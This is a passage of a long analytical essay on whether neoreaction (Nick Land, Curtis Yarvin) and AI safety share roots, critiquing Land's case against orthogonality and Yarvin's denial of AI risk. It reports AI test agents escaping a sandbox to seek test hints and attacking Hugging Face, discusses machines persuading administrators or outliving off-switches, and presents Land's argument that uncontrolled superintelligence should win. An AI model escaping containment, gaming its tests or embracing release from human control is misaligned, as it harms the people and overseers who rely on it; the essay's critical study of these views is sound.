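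*Professional Philosophy in the Age of Neoreaction*, an essay on the blog It's Her Factory, accepts that the sources differ but still supports the connection. It calls the Dark Enlightenment "neoreaction that leans continental" and TESCREAL "neoreaction that leans analytic". Continental philosophy here means the French and German tradition that Land came from, and analytic philosophy means the mostly English-speaking tradition of Peter Singer, who influenced Effective Altruism. According to the essay, both share a reactionary posthumanism. As it stands, the argument settles the question by definition, because it calls both of them neoreaction.

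The same essay contains a better argument, which works against its own classification. If reading Deleuze made people neoreactionaries, American departments of continental philosophy would be full of them, and they are not. The author attributes this to the readers' colleagues. Analytic philosophers had pushed continental philosophy to the margins of the American profession, where it survived by allying itself with African-American, Latin American and feminist philosophy. A student who read Deleuze was likely to be reading Charles Mills and bell hooks as well, often alongside Black classmates, and Land's later politics found no audience there. This account is plausible, though it rests on one philosopher's knowledge of the departments and not on a survey of opinions. It also suggests that the people around us affect our politics more than the books we start from, which makes shared intellectual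 roots less interesting than membership in the same community.

Today's AI safety field has other sources too. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, both began warning publicly about superintelligence in 2023, after decades in academic research. Hinton had come to think that digital minds might have a decisive advantage over brains, because thousands of identical copies can pool what each learns. Bengio changed his mind after the release of ChatGPT. Neither came to the issue through the Extropians, and thousands of younger researchers joined the field because people like Hinton and Bengio were worried.

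Their histories make it hard to describe the present field as an offshoot of one mailing list. But they don't change where Bostrom and Yudkowsky came from, and the independence is only partial. Hinton may have come to his worry on his own, but he argues that a capable machine would try to gain control because control helps with almost any goal, which is close to what Omohundro argued in 2008.

### Quarrels within a family

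The obvious reply is that people in the same movement can disagree, and Torres made it in 2023 about Andreessen and Yudkowsky. In Torres's account, the movement began in hope, but as superintelligent machines seemed to get closer, some believers came to fear that the plan would backfire. The movement now has "AI doomers" at one end, "AI accelerationists" at the other, and organisations in between that think the dangers are serious but manageable. On this account, they all believe that advanced technology is the way to a magnificent future.

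Torres has good evidence for this in Yudkowsky's case. When asked how many people could acceptably die to prevent AGI, Yudkowsky replied that enough people should survive to form a viable population, because then "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday". Someone who only wanted to keep everyone alive would have answered differently. Yudkowsky and Andreessen do seem to want much the same future and to disagree about which policy would prevent it.

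Groups with shared intellectual roots have split like this before. After Hegel died in 1831, his followers disagreed over what he had meant, especially by his claim that the rational is actual and the actual is rational. The Right Hegelians took this as a defence of the Prussian state and the Protestant church, which existed and must therefore embody reason. The Left Hegelians, among them Ludwig Feuerbach and the young Karl Marx, thought that anything irrational, including the Prussian state, had no claim to go on existing. Bruno Bauer moved from the Right to the Left within a few years. Nobody doubts that both sides descended from Hegel, and their disagreement about church and state isn't evidence against it.

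Land's own movement also split. Mark Fisher, another member of the CCRU, became one of the best-known writers on the British left. The Paris End (2026) describes left-wing accelerationists publishing manifestos for "fully automated luxury communism" in the 2010s. Their ideas had the same origin as those of Land's followers, but they wanted nearly the opposite society.

These cases show that thinkers can share an intellectual ancestry and still disagree, but they also make that ancestry much less useful to a critic. We can't infer from Marx's descent from Hegel whether he supported the Prussian monarchy, or from Yudkowsky's descent from the Extropians what he thinks of the monarchy Yarvin proposes.

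A school of thought may also keep a method from an earlier one while rejecting its conclusions, as Marx kept a version of Hegel's dialectic. The Point's *Homo Algorithmicus* groups Yudkowsky and Yarvin together as former bloggers from "the rationalist community and its offshoots". It associates that community with confidence in calculation and with "high decoupling", the habit of judging an argument apart from its usual associations. Disagreement over AI can't refute the claim that they share a method, since two people with the same method can start from different facts. But the method is hardly unique to them. Brennan makes a similar point about the thought experiments that Torres finds disturbing, most of which would be ordinary in any seminar on analytic ethics.

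It is also unclear whether neoreaction belongs to the family that Torres describes. If the members share a hope for human or posthuman flourishing, Land isn't one of them, because he expects nothing human to survive and doesn't mind. Torres has since drawn the boundary differently. A passage reprinted in Naked Capitalism's *Coffee Break* (2025) places nearly all TESCREAL views somewhere between wanting something else to replace humanity and not minding if it does. Land clearly fits that description. Yudkowsky fits it less well, since he has spent most of his career trying to stop a machine from replacing humanity, although Torres could answer that Yudkowsky objects only to the wrong kind of replacement.

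Neoreaction's clearest personal link to this family of movements is with the accelerationists. Andreessen has called Land his "favorite philosopher", according to Kritik Bakis' *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher*. Land's popularity with opponents of AI safety is at best evidence of an indirect connection between neoreaction and AI safety, rather than of shared roots.

Torres treats doomers, who want to keep superintelligent machines under control, and accelerationists, who want to build them as fast as possible, as members of one ideological family, but is less convincing on what would count as evidence against that family's existence. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published a book in 2025 that warned of human extinction. Torres's Truthdig review, *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, presents the warning as cover for a transhumanist agenda.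 Such an agenda may exist, but Yudkowsky has been fairly open about it. Torres told Sirius that Yudkowsky had said on a popular podcast that he grew up expecting to live forever. If support for AI, opposition to AI and fear of AI all count as signs of membership, a person's views on AI can't be evidence for or against it.

Torres defines a TESCREAList in two ways, which adds to the difficulty. One definition is a person who endorses most or all of the seven ideologies, which a researcher could test by asking people what they believe. The other is anyone "linked to more than one" of them. The second definition includes Torres, a former transhumanist and longtermist who says they took part in the movement for a decade, and almost any other critic who used to belong. Brennan points out that Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, which puts Torres and Yudkowsky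 on the same side of the main policy question. This agreement doesn't show that they share an ideology, and the same caution should apply to links with Yarvin.

### How much the disagreement weighs

Evidence supports one hypothesis over another to the extent that it is more probable if the first is true than if the second is. The ratio of the two probabilities is the *likelihood ratio*. Multiplying the starting odds by this ratio gives the odds one should hold after seeing the evidence.

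One hypothesis is that neoreaction and AI safety developed in the same community, and the other is that they developed in separate ones. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| Observation | Probability if they shared a community | Probability if they did not | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| They disagree about controlling AI | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.83 |
| Given that they disagree, a leading writer on one side attacks the other's technical concepts in detail | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4 |

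Disagreement is common inside communities and outside them, so it would move someone who started at even odds only slightly, to about 45% for a common community. The second observation is stronger evidence, because people rarely master the vocabulary of a group they have no contact with. Multiplying the two ratios gives odds of 3.3 to 1, or about 77%. On these numbers, Land's attack on orthogonality favours a common community, even though it looks at first like the best evidence that he has nothing to do with AI safety.

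The result depends mostly on the 0.1 in the table. By the end of 2014, Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* was a bestseller, and anyone could learn the vocabulary from it. Raising the 0.1 to 0.3 to allow for this lowers the result to about 53%, which is of little use. An attack written before the book came out is therefore better evidence of contact than one written afterwards, and Land was already attacking orthogonality in 2013. Even so, he could have read Bostrom's paper without knowing anyone who had written or discussed it.

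The same disagreement is much stronger evidence against common premises. If Land and Yudkowsky held the same beliefs about what superintelligent machines would want and whether humans should stay in charge, they would be very unlikely to reach opposite conclusions about controlling those machines. Suppose the probability of opposite conclusions is 0.05 if their beliefs match and 0.6 if they differ. The likelihood ratio is then 12 to 1 against common premises, and someone who started at even odds would now give common premises a probability of about 8%.

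Neoreaction's rejection of alignment is strong evidence against the common-premises claim, at least where the premises concern AI. Together with Alexander's and Yudkowsky's repudiations, it is also evidence against the idea that the leading writers share a politics. It is compatible with narrower agreements, such as a belief that an intelligence explosion is coming. Only the separate argument about sources counts against common ancestry, and it is fairly good against a link through Land but weaker against one through Yarvin's libertarianism. The rejection doesn't refute the common-community claim, which the detail of Land's criticism may even support. It doesn't weaken the recruitment claim either, because converts needn't keep their earlier beliefs.

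## Nick Land's argument against orthogonality

Land argued against the orthogonality thesis in short posts on his blog, Xenosystems, during the 2010s. He never set the argument out in one place, and several of the posts are replies to other bloggers, but they fit together well enough to reconstruct it:

1. Everything that living things want for its own sake began as a means to something else.
2. The means that serve almost any goal are the basic AI drives, so these are the only real purposes there are.
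3. Greater intelligence helps with all the others, so it is the chief of them.
4. A mind free to improve its own intelligence will outcompete a mind tied to a goal that somebody else gave it.
5. Friendly AI would have a goal of that kind, so it will lose.
6. Nobody should want it to win either, because intelligence is the best guide anyone has to what is worth wanting.

Someone could accept the first five steps of Land's argument and be horrified by them, but the sixth makes him an opponent of AI safety rather than an unusually pessimistic supporter of it.

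### Means that turn into ends

Land starts from a premise his opponents accept, that the basic AI drives serve almost any final goal. Bostrom and Yudkowsky regard the drives as means to a final goal, which could be paperclips or anything else. Land thinks there are no goals beyond the drives. In the central passage of his post "Against Orthogonality", which Malcolm Pollack reproduces in *Of Machines and Monkeys* (2017), Land claims that the drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes". His reason is that nature produces terminal values, which Bostrom calls final goals, only "through hypertrophy of an instrumental value". Hypertrophy is the overgrowth of an organ.

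A sweet tooth is a simple example. Our ancestors who liked sweet fruit got more calories and so left more children. The liking served reproduction, yet people now eat cake because they enjoy it, and some become pastry cooks. Pollack, a critic of Land's, finds it plausible that altruism, justice and love began in a similar way, at least if nothing exists outside nature. But he objects that Land rules out any purpose from outside nature, which Land may believe but can't know. Pollack thinks a purpose above all others would have to come from God.

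Land's argument has a gap even if we leave God out of it. A desire's origin doesn't determine what the desire is for now. Evolution probably explains why a couple who adopt a baby feel tenderness toward infants, but they aren't trying to spread their genes. If a means can become an end, then nature has produced many odd final values, such as the enjoyment of pastry, and few of them are on Omohundro's list. That is roughly what a believer in orthogonality would expect. Land needs some further reason to think that these odd values won't last.

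### A mind that examines its own goals

Land bases his argument against orthogonality on the nature of intelligence. In "Stupid Monsters" he asks whether a superintelligence devoted to making paperclips is possible. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, reviews this post and many others in *Book Review Xenosystems* (2024). By her account, Land holds that an advanced intelligence acts on itself whenever it thinks, so it would examine its goals as well as its means of reaching them. He doubts that anything could rebuild itself completely without questioning its goal of making paperclips.

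Land points to evolution, which failed to make humans care about spreading their genes. Contraception is the usual example. He adds that Moses also failed with his own people in the long run. Yudkowsky uses evolution too, as a warning that a process meant to produce one goal may produce another. Both men therefore expect a superintelligence to escape the purpose its makers intended, but they disagree about what it would want next. Yudkowsky expects something arbitrary, while Land expects it to want more intelligence. Humans are only one case, but they favour Yudkowsky's view, because once free of their genes' interests, most of them pursued things like football, gossip and cake rather than more intelligence.

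Land and Bostrom disagree partly because they define intelligence differently. Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. Land, in a post called "What is Intelligence?", means a process that corrects its own behaviour in response to results and so builds up order around itself. A brilliant paperclip machine is coherent on Bostrom's definition, but on Land's it would lack part of intelligence if it could never correct its goal. Land can define the word this way, but a machine that can design a plague and outwit an army is just as dangerous if we call it unintelligent.

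In "More thought", Land goes further and says that intelligence "has to be a value for itself" to become anything. He thinks a slave is not fully an intelligence. Taylor finds this convincing about people over short periods. She finds it harder to rule out a machine that keeps its beliefs and goals strictly apart, because it would already think a great deal and a little more reflection wouldn't change it much. But she thinks such a machine would be hard to build on purpose. Work at MIRI suggested that if designers get the architecture wrong, a process inside the system can take over and pursue its own aims. This makes a stable paperclip maximiser harder to build, but it isn't reassuring, because the new aims might be just as pointless.

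Land also seems to have found it odd that making paperclips doesn't make the machine more intelligent. This comes from Book Summaries' *Anthropol*, an unsigned digest of a seminar he gave in 2015, and the digest is at best a rough guide to what he said. The observation is correct, but it doesn't count against orthogonality, because a goal doesn't have to improve the abilities used to pursue it. A banker, for example, may work for forty years to buy paintings that don't benefit the bank.

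### Two pills for Gandhi

Yudkowsky used a thought experiment about Gandhi to explain why a capable machine would protect its goals. Someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he knows that people would die if he took it, and he doesn't want that. He doesn't need to value staying the same, since his opposition to killing is reason enough. A paperclip machine would refuse to become a staple machine for the same kind of reason.

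In "Will-to-Think", which Taylor considers probably his best essay on the subject, Land calls this example "more of an obstacle than an aid to thought". He proposes a different pill, which would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent but might also change his values in ways he can't foresee. If Gandhi refuses it, he keeps whatever mistakes his present values contain, and he may never be clever enough to notice them. Land asks whether there is "anything we trust above intelligence" as a guide to doing the right thing. He answers that there isn't, and that people who think otherwise contradict themselves and can't maintain their position for long.

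Yudkowsky's pill would change Gandhi's values in a known way and bring him no benefit, so the example shows only that an agent has reason to avoid a change it knows to be bad by its own standards. A machine rewriting its own code would face a choice closer to Land's pill, which has a known benefit and an unknown effect on values.

Yudkowsky's way of reasoning can deal with the second pill as well. Suppose that Gandhi, judging by his present values, expects to do 10 units of good without the pill. If he takes it and still cares about people, he will do 100. If he takes it and stops caring, he will do 200 units of harm. (These numbers are invented.) With *p* as the probability that he stops caring, he should take the pill if

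100(1 − *p*) − 200*p* > 10,

which holds when *p* is below 0.3. So Gandhi would take a pill that he considered fairly safe and refuse one that he considered risky. Nothing in orthogonality tells him to refuse every change, and a paperclip machine would do a similar sum before each upgrade.

Land would object to the 200 units of harm. In his view, Gandhi is judging the cleverer mind by the standards of the duller one, and if intelligence is the best guide to what is worth wanting, the new values will be an improvement. If that outcome also counts as 100 units of good, Gandhi should take the pill whatever *p* is. The two sides disagree about how to score this one outcome. Land rescores it because he thinks greater intelligence brings better values, which is the claim defenders of orthogonality deny. His thought experiment can't refute them, because people's answers will depend on whether they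 already agree with him.

Taylor says she would take the pill. Her reason is more modest than Land's, and I think most readers would find it harder to dismiss. She argues that people's values are so vague that they don't cover most of the universe until someone has thought about them. A rabbit, for example, has no preference about how to turn stars into computers. Freezing one's values before reflecting on them would therefore be a mistake, but it doesn't follow that everyone who reflects will reach the same values.

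Land's argument about Gandhi's ignorance is stronger. Gandhi has to estimate *p* before he takes the pill, and a dull mind is bad at guessing what a brilliant one will want. A self-improving machine would have the same trouble with each of its successors, so it would have its own alignment problem. A careful machine might stop to solve that problem, and a reckless one might overtake it in the meantime.

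### Would the paperclip machine lose?

Land's claim that Friendly AI is futile depends on this sort of race. The title of his post "Pythia Unbound" refers to the priestess who spoke for the oracle at Delphi. Bostrom had discussed an "oracle" AI, which only answers questions and so looks safer than a machine that acts. Land reviews the argument that such a machine might escape anyway, and then welcomes that prospect. He uses "Pythia" as a name for intelligence with no master, which any machine built to serve human values would have to compete against.

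The standard reply is that no matter how strongly a machine pursues the basic drives, it can still have some other final goal. It might try to survive, grow and become more intelligent so that it can make paperclips later. Finding the drives in every successful machine would therefore not reveal any machine's final goal.

Land's argument would need competition to favour machines that care only about growth over machines with other goals. Suppose one machine cares only about growth and increases its resources by 10% a year, while a rival spends a hundredth of its gains on paperclips and so grows by 9.9%. The first machine would be about 2.5 times as large as the second after a thousand years, and about 8,900 times as large after ten thousand. Selection can act on very small differences if it has enough time. But a paperclip machine that can plan would foresee this and make no paperclips until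 it had beaten its rivals. It would therefore grow by 10% too, and competition would favour neither machine.

Taylor thinks that even a friendly AI and a paperclip maximiser would agree on what to do for perhaps millions of years. Both would turn most of the Earth into computing hardware, harvest the Sun's energy and send self-copying probes across the galaxy. They would disagree only about what she calls "luxury consumerism" in the distant future, when one would build a utopia and the other paperclips. She may be wrong about this, because if people want to go on living on the physical Earth, a friendly AI would have to act differently almost immediately. Still, the more alike the two would behave, the less anyone could learn about final goals by watching which machines succeed.

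In April 2026 a defender of Land on LessWrong made a more careful version of the argument. The defender granted that a paperclip maximiser is possible and that a superintelligence needn't be kind to humans, and disputed only that we should expect machines with such goals to win. The defender argued that a narrow goal takes work to maintain. A paperclip is bent wire of a size people find handy. As the machine's understanding of physics changes, it has to keep working out what counts as a paperclip in the new terms, and it may get this wrong. A rival that simply wants more capability doesn't have to do the same work. Over a long contest, this extra work would have the same kind of effect as the second machine's spending a hundredth of its gains on paperclips, except that the work couldn't be put off until later.

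This is the best form of the selection argument, because it identifies a disadvantage that competition could select against. But nobody knows how large that disadvantage is. A machine able to take apart a planet could presumably store a definition of a paperclip. "More capability" also needs a definition that survives changes in physics. A machine whose only goal was to become more intelligent would have to decide which of its possible successors counted as more intelligent, perhaps when they were good at different things, and it could get this wrong too.

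The same writer argued from human history that goals seem to become more general as intelligence grows. An old primate urge to see what lay in the next valley, for example, has led people to map the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang. Some goals do become more general, but the writer admitted that people also built Las Vegas, which suggests that others do not.

A bigger difficulty is that selection requires competition. A machine with a silly goal, such as making paperclips, might get ahead early and disable all its rivals, which would end the competition. Bostrom calls a single power with no rivals a *singleton*. Land's defender agreed that this was the central issue, but replied that a singleton would always need intelligence to watch for new threats, repair itself and police its own copies. That is true, but the machine could do all this in order to keep making paperclips, so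 the reply gives no reason for its goal to change.

People might also end the contest on purpose, as Alexander argued in answer to Land in 2014. LessWrong readers have since made the same argument, using the analogy of a body whose immune system keeps it from becoming a battlefield. Land has an answer in "Hell-Baked", where he says that Darwinian processes "have no limits relative to us", meaning that no government or machine can step outside selection and stop it.

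Taylor doubts that Land can hold this position consistently. Land develops Yarvin's company-states into a theory on which governments, like firms, survive by experimenting and learning. If the theory is right, a good enough government could use it to predict which experiments would fail, without having to compete to find out, and nobody would gain much by leaving to try them. Land's own theory therefore suggests how a government might succeed permanently. A friendly superintelligence could do the same if it got there first, though Land is surely right that getting there first would be very hard.

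### Taylor's middle position

Bostrom pictures intelligence and final goals as orthogonal, or perpendicular, axes of a graph, where an agent can sit almost anywhere. Land says the real path is a *diagonal*, with goals that change as intelligence rises. Taylor rejects both pictures. Her *obliqueness thesis* is that minds don't divide neatly into beliefs, which improve with intelligence, and goals, which stay fixed. She argues that much of what we call a mind's goals will shift as it becomes more intelligent, but not toward any single set of goals.

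Her first argument is about whether an agent's preferences are consistent. Suppose a man prefers apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples. A trader can sell him an apple for his pear and a penny, then a plum for the apple and a penny, then a pear for the plum and a penny. He ends up with his original pear and three pennies fewer. Clever agents tend to notice such loops and remove them, as the standard theory of rational choice requires, but dull agents can't, partly because checking a large set of preferences for loops takes a lot of computation. So the kind of preferences an agent has depends to some extent on its intelligence, and the two axes are not quite independent.

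Another argument is that a goal can be defined in terms that later turn out not to describe the world. Someone whose greatest wish is to please the spirits of her ancestors might come to believe that there are no spirits. She could then honour their memory, look after their descendants, or give the whole thing up. Neither her old wish, which assumed that the spirits existed, nor her new knowledge determines which she should choose. A machine whose goal refers to paperclips or human happiness could face the same problem after a revolution in physics or psychology.

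These arguments also pose a problem for Land. Rational choice theory requires preferences to be consistent but doesn't restrict their content, so two perfectly consistent agents can want opposite things. Taylor concludes that goals don't converge even at the limit of intelligence. She isn't convinced that Land has refuted Yudkowsky, and thinks he mostly addresses weaker versions of Yudkowsky's position held by other neoreactionaries. She accepts that something close to a paperclip maximiser is possible in theory, and asks how anyone would defeat one that already existed.

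Taylor's examples mostly don't undermine Bostrom's version of orthogonality, because it concerns only what is possible in principle. They are a bigger problem for Yudkowsky's stronger claim that giving an intelligent agent a particular goal adds no difficulty beyond that of working out how to achieve it. If goals shift with every change in a machine's picture of the world, some will be much harder to install than others.

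But the argument for doom requires only the possibility that a machine becomes very powerful while its goals remain bad for people, rather than the stronger claim. A goal that drifts unpredictably supports the argument as well as a fixed one, and the drift gives the machine's makers another thing to worry about. Taylor herself isn't optimistic. She suggests that humanity's influence on the far future may be like the QWERTY keyboard, an accident of early technology that later machines keep because changing it is too much trouble. She thinks this is more likely than Friendly AI.

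### Winning and being right

Land has to show both what a superintelligence would want and that people should be glad about it. His posts on the second point are less like forecasts and more like polemic.

In "Monkey Business" (2013), Land answers Anissimov, who had written that the economy must serve something beyond itself. Land argues that modern history consists of means turning into ends. People build a factory to earn a living, and soon they get up, eat and sleep at the hours that suit the factory. He uses "monkey business" to mean the human ends that the economy supposedly serves, such as status and mating. In his view, anyone who insists that machines keep serving these ends is arguing "for the perpetuation of stupidity". In "Romantic Delusion" he calls organising society to meet human needs "a degraded perversion".

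Another blogger, writing as Nyan, had proposed asking separately whether an unconstrained intelligence explosion is possible, whether it is feasible, and whether anybody should want one. This sensible division distinguishes what will win from what ought to win. In "Will-to-Think", Land tries to remove that distinction.

Land's argument rests partly on a prediction that minds that put thought first will defeat minds that put something else first, so the others' preferences won't matter in the end. But winning a contest doesn't make the winner good, any more than wiping out many villages made the Black Death good. If the prediction is right, people have a reason to prepare for defeat or look for a way out of the contest, but only those who already admire strength will see it as a reason to change sides.

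One of Land's admirers, commenting under Pollack's post, suggested that people should favour intelligence even if they care about something else, because intelligence survives. Land doesn't expect the winning intelligence to reward its supporters, though the advice would be good if it did. He has said since 1994 that nothing human will make it out of the near future, and he has never suggested that people who helped would be an exception.

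Land also argues, more subtly, that we cannot "agree to think about it without already deciding", because anyone who stops to consider whether to follow the will to think is already following it. On this view, opponents must either refuse to think, and lose, or think, and concede. This proves too little. Considering a question commits a person to some thought about that question, but not to thinking without limit or to ranking thought above everything else she cares about. People regularly think hard about whether to have an operation and then decide against it.

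Even someone who wanted unlimited thought for herself would have no obvious reason to want Pythia, which is somebody else. In the thought experiment, Gandhi takes the pill and becomes cleverer, but AI safety researchers worry about a case in which a machine takes it and Gandhi stays as he is. Land's conclusion that "what we really want, is Pythia" follows only if people regard a superintelligence as a continuation of themselves. Taylor notices this and says that Land's concern for machine intelligence reflects an "extended identity", a loose sense of where the self ends. She has some sympathy with that attitude, but Land's reasoning doesn't count against people who say they don't share it.

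Pollack uses Land's own naturalism against him. If nature contains no purposes except those that evolution happened to produce, then it provides no basis for ranking intelligence above friendship, and Pollack may choose the health and happiness of human societies as his goal for any reason he likes. He ends by declaring himself "with the monkeys". Land can reply that the monkeys will lose, but that is a forecast, and his premises leave him no argument that their losing would be good.

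### What Land keeps of the argument for doom

Set beside the founders' argument, Land's position looks like this.

| | Founders of AI safety | Land |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | To be feared unless people solve alignment first | To be welcomed |
| Basic AI drives | Means to almost any final goal | The only real purposes |
| Orthogonality | True | False |
| Can humans keep control? | Perhaps, with enough work beforehand | No |
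| Should they? | Yes | No |

Land therefore accepts the prediction of doom. He holds it more firmly than the founders did when they began, because they thought a solution might exist. When opponents said that a superintelligence with only the basic drives would mean the end of humanity, he answered that this was no reason to think it untrue.

Land's denial of orthogonality does not make the forecast for humans any better. His machine would pursue its own growth instead of making paperclips, but it would need the same steel and electricity. Land and Yudkowsky agree more with each other about what would happen to humans than either does with an optimist who thinks that wisdom and kindness go together.

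This makes the common-premises claim partly right. Like the founders of AI safety, Land expects machines to improve themselves, seek power and escape. But he rejects orthogonality, which makes the paperclip maximiser possible but also lets the founders hope for a superintelligent machine that is good to humans. He also doesn't share their view that humanity is worth saving. Critics can therefore correctly say that Land and the founders both expect a godlike machine, but not that they want the same thing from it.

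Taylor puts the two sides closer together. She divides people with views on AI into Land's followers, people who want to build a friendly superintelligence, and ordinary people who would like a nice life and no superintelligence. She thinks the second group is closer in outlook to Land's followers than to ordinary people, because both want to remake the galaxy. But she expects that group to side politically with ordinary people to slow Land's followers down. Her view deserves some weight because she has worked at MIRI and read Land closely, but the similarity she sees applies to people with Yudkowsky's ambitions. A researcher who tests chatbots for a government institute may well belong among the ordinary people.

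Land's position on AI has not changed in his recent interviews. In Compact's *The Faith of Nick Land*, published in late 2025, he admits that Donald Trump's return to office surprised him and says he is in "back to the drawing board mode" about politics, but he makes no such admission about AI. He is pleased that large language models came from training rather than explicit programming, and remarks that "no one knows what's going on in an LLM". AI safety researchers often cite this as a reason for alarm, whereas Land sees it as the triumph of decentralised technology over top-down control that he was already predicting in the 1990s.

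Land's reasons for thinking resistance futile have changed, however. On Xenosystems he argued from competition. He now speaks of providence and of a "directed historical process", and Compact quotes him as calling it heretical to suppose that God's plan for the world could go off course. An argument from competition can fail if somebody shows how the competition might end. It is hard to see what would count against an argument from providence, which protects it from refutation but also makes it less informative.

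Land also uses his opponents' term "alignment", but he reverses its meaning. "The only agency that remains is alignment," he says in Sobchak's *In conversation with Nick Land, the ‘father of accelerationism’*, a Spectator interview from October 2025. He means that people should listen to what is happening and cooperate with it, whereas in AI safety alignment is something people do to machines. In the same interview he says that acceleration "isn't progress" and compares it to entropy. This sounds less cheerful than his old posts, but he is talking about the decay of political institutions, and he declines to call himself an optimist or a pessimist.

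Early in 2026 Land spoke at a party in San Francisco. Many of the young people who gathered around him afterwards said they worked for AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the New Yorker profile that Kritik Bakis reposted, the musician Grimes asked him whether people could direct AI toward human ends or whether it would simply eat the universe. Land told her that history has a destination, though not one for humans, and predicted that AI "will persuade you that technology eating the universe is more beautiful".

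This is his Gandhi pill scenario again, except that everyone takes the pill at once. When Grimes said she felt an urge to make it all stop, Land told her that she would change her mind, not that she was wrong about beauty. Perhaps she will, but Yudkowsky's Gandhi could also predict that the first pill would change his mind, which is why he refused it.

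## Curtis Yarvin's denial of AI risk, and neoreactionaries who accepted it

In two essays from the early 2020s, Yarvin argued that clever machines will remain tools because intelligence brings much less power than Yudkowsky supposes. The later essay, *The diminishing returns of intelligence*, probably dates from 2022. In it Yarvin, who was born in 1973, calls himself "almost fifty" and makes fun of a story Yudkowsky had published in June 2022, in which diamond-like bacteria kill everyone on Earth in the same second. A reader's comment on the essay suggests that Yarvin had been making similar arguments since the year before.

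### A machine that people can unplug

A reader summarises the earlier essay in a LessWrong thread, *What's the LW take on Curtis Yarvin's article about AI safety?* Yarvin argues that an AI can act only in the virtual world, while people can also act in the physical one. The machine relies on people for its electricity, and although people have come to rely on computers too, they do so much less completely. People therefore have power over the machine, and Yarvin compares the relationship to slavery, with the machine as the slave.

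Software with no connection to anything can do very little, but the reader who summarised the essay replied that the balance of power would shift as machines became part of the economy and government. A country whose hospitals, banks and power stations all ran on AI could turn it off only by shutting down those services. A machine can also act on the physical world through people, much as company directors run factories by sending messages.

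An off switch is also useful only to someone who knows there is a reason to press it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them off the internet. They went looking for hints to the problems in their test, as Mounk recounts in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, an interview with a Stanford lecturer. OpenAI's technical report dates the resulting attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to 11–13 July. On 20 July, OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible, and it then moved to contain them. Yarvin is therefore right that people had the upper hand, but by then the attack had been over for a week.

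Yarvin's earlier essay also contains a first version of his argument about diminishing returns. He gives a cat an IQ of 14, a person 140 and a superintelligence 14,000. He argues that the person understands addition much better than the cat does, but the superintelligence doesn't understand it much better than the person does.

This is true of addition, because people have already mastered it. Other readers in the thread pointed instead to protein folding. Biologists had tried for decades to predict how proteins fold, and then an AI system did it. One reader took this as a sign that future systems might design new forms of life, which no human can do. Speed might be enough even without new abilities. A machine that thought only as well as a good engineer but a hundred times as fast would do 200 days of thinking in a weekend.

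### The system administrator and the emperor's nose

In the second essay, Yarvin concludes that "there is no AI risk because intelligence experiences a curve of diminishing returns". He thinks the smartest people alive are already close to the top of that curve. He says an infinite intelligence would be much more useful than they are, but wouldn't have the "quasi-magical" powers that Yudkowsky attributes to it. He advises people who study AI risk to pocket their grant money and go to the beach.

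Yarvin's first of two reasons concerns persuasion. In Yudkowsky's stories, a machine talks its way out of confinement. Yarvin asks his readers to imagine it trying this on a Unix system administrator, the person who keeps a firm's servers running. Yarvin argues that the administrator will ignore anything that strikes him as weird, and will give a line of text in a log much less weight than an email from his boss. The machine can therefore get him to do only what a message he finds normal would lead him to do. That limit depends on the administrator's mind, so making the machine cleverer doesn't change it.

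This is a good reply to anyone who imagines a sentence that enslaves whoever reads it. But fraudsters already work entirely within the limits that Yarvin describes, and an email that appears to come from the boss is their standard method. Yarvin sees this coming and answers that the machine's hacking powers are fantasy too, so his argument about persuasion partly depends on his argument about hacking. The machine could also write to more than one administrator. If each had a one in a thousand chance of falling for a message, and the machine tried 5,000 of them, the chance that at least one would give in is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99%. (The numbers are invented, and in reality the early failures might raise an alarm.)

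Yarvin's other reason is that even clever inference is less accurate than direct measurement. He borrows an example from the physicist Richard Feynman, in which people want to know the length of the Emperor of China's nose but nobody has ever seen him. Feynman used it to make fun of averaging, since the average of ten thousand ignorant guesses looks precise but is uninformative. Yarvin argues that a brilliant machine could study portraits of the emperor's relatives and the DNA evidence, and might guess better than any person could, but the emperor's doctor would always get a more accurate answer by measuring the nose with calipers.

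Yarvin then treats computer security as the same kind of problem. A browser sends a GET request to fetch a web page, and in theory the request changes nothing on the server. Yarvin had evidently relied on this in an earlier post, because he opens the essay by conceding to commenters who had sent him examples of GET requests that broke into servers. He accepts that some servers must be open to such an attack, but he thinks unlimited intelligence would give only a limited advantage in finding them, as it would in guessing the length of the nose.

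The comparison doesn't work, because nobody can deduce the length of a nose without some measurement, whereas a person with a copy of a program's code has all the data needed to find a flaw in it. Finding the flaw requires noticing a pattern, which is what Yarvin says intelligence is for.

Yarvin had mocked the idea of a machine taking over the world by planting a line in a log for an administrator to read. One of his commenters cited Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used free logging software. An attacker could take over a server by getting it to record one specially written line of text, and no administrator had to read it. The flaw was in public code, on millions of machines, for years before anyone reported it in 2021.

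The same commenter compared superintelligence with chess programs, which shows another weakness in the argument. Returns can diminish steeply in the quality of each move and still be large in a contest. Under the standard chess rating system, a player rated *d* points above an opponent should expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

of the available points. A lead of 100 points gives 64%, and a lead of 700, which is roughly how far the best programs are ahead of the best humans, gives 98%. The program's moves are mostly only a little better than a grandmaster's, but it wins nearly every game that isn't drawn. Yarvin could fairly reply that chess players can see the whole board, while a machine trying to take over a country would face a great many unmeasured noses.

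### Hacking and mathematics in 2026

Yarvin wrote before ChatGPT's release or at most a few months after it, when nobody could check his claim that people have already found most of the patterns. Most of the evidence since then goes against his claim.

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos. Zvi Mowshowitz described it in *AI #164*, an issue of his weekly AI newsletter, as a large jump in hacking ability. It could build complicated attacks on the world's most important software by itself. Anthropic gave it only to selected security firms so that they could repair the software first. Human experts had been examining much of that software for years, so there were more patterns left to find than Yarvin thought.

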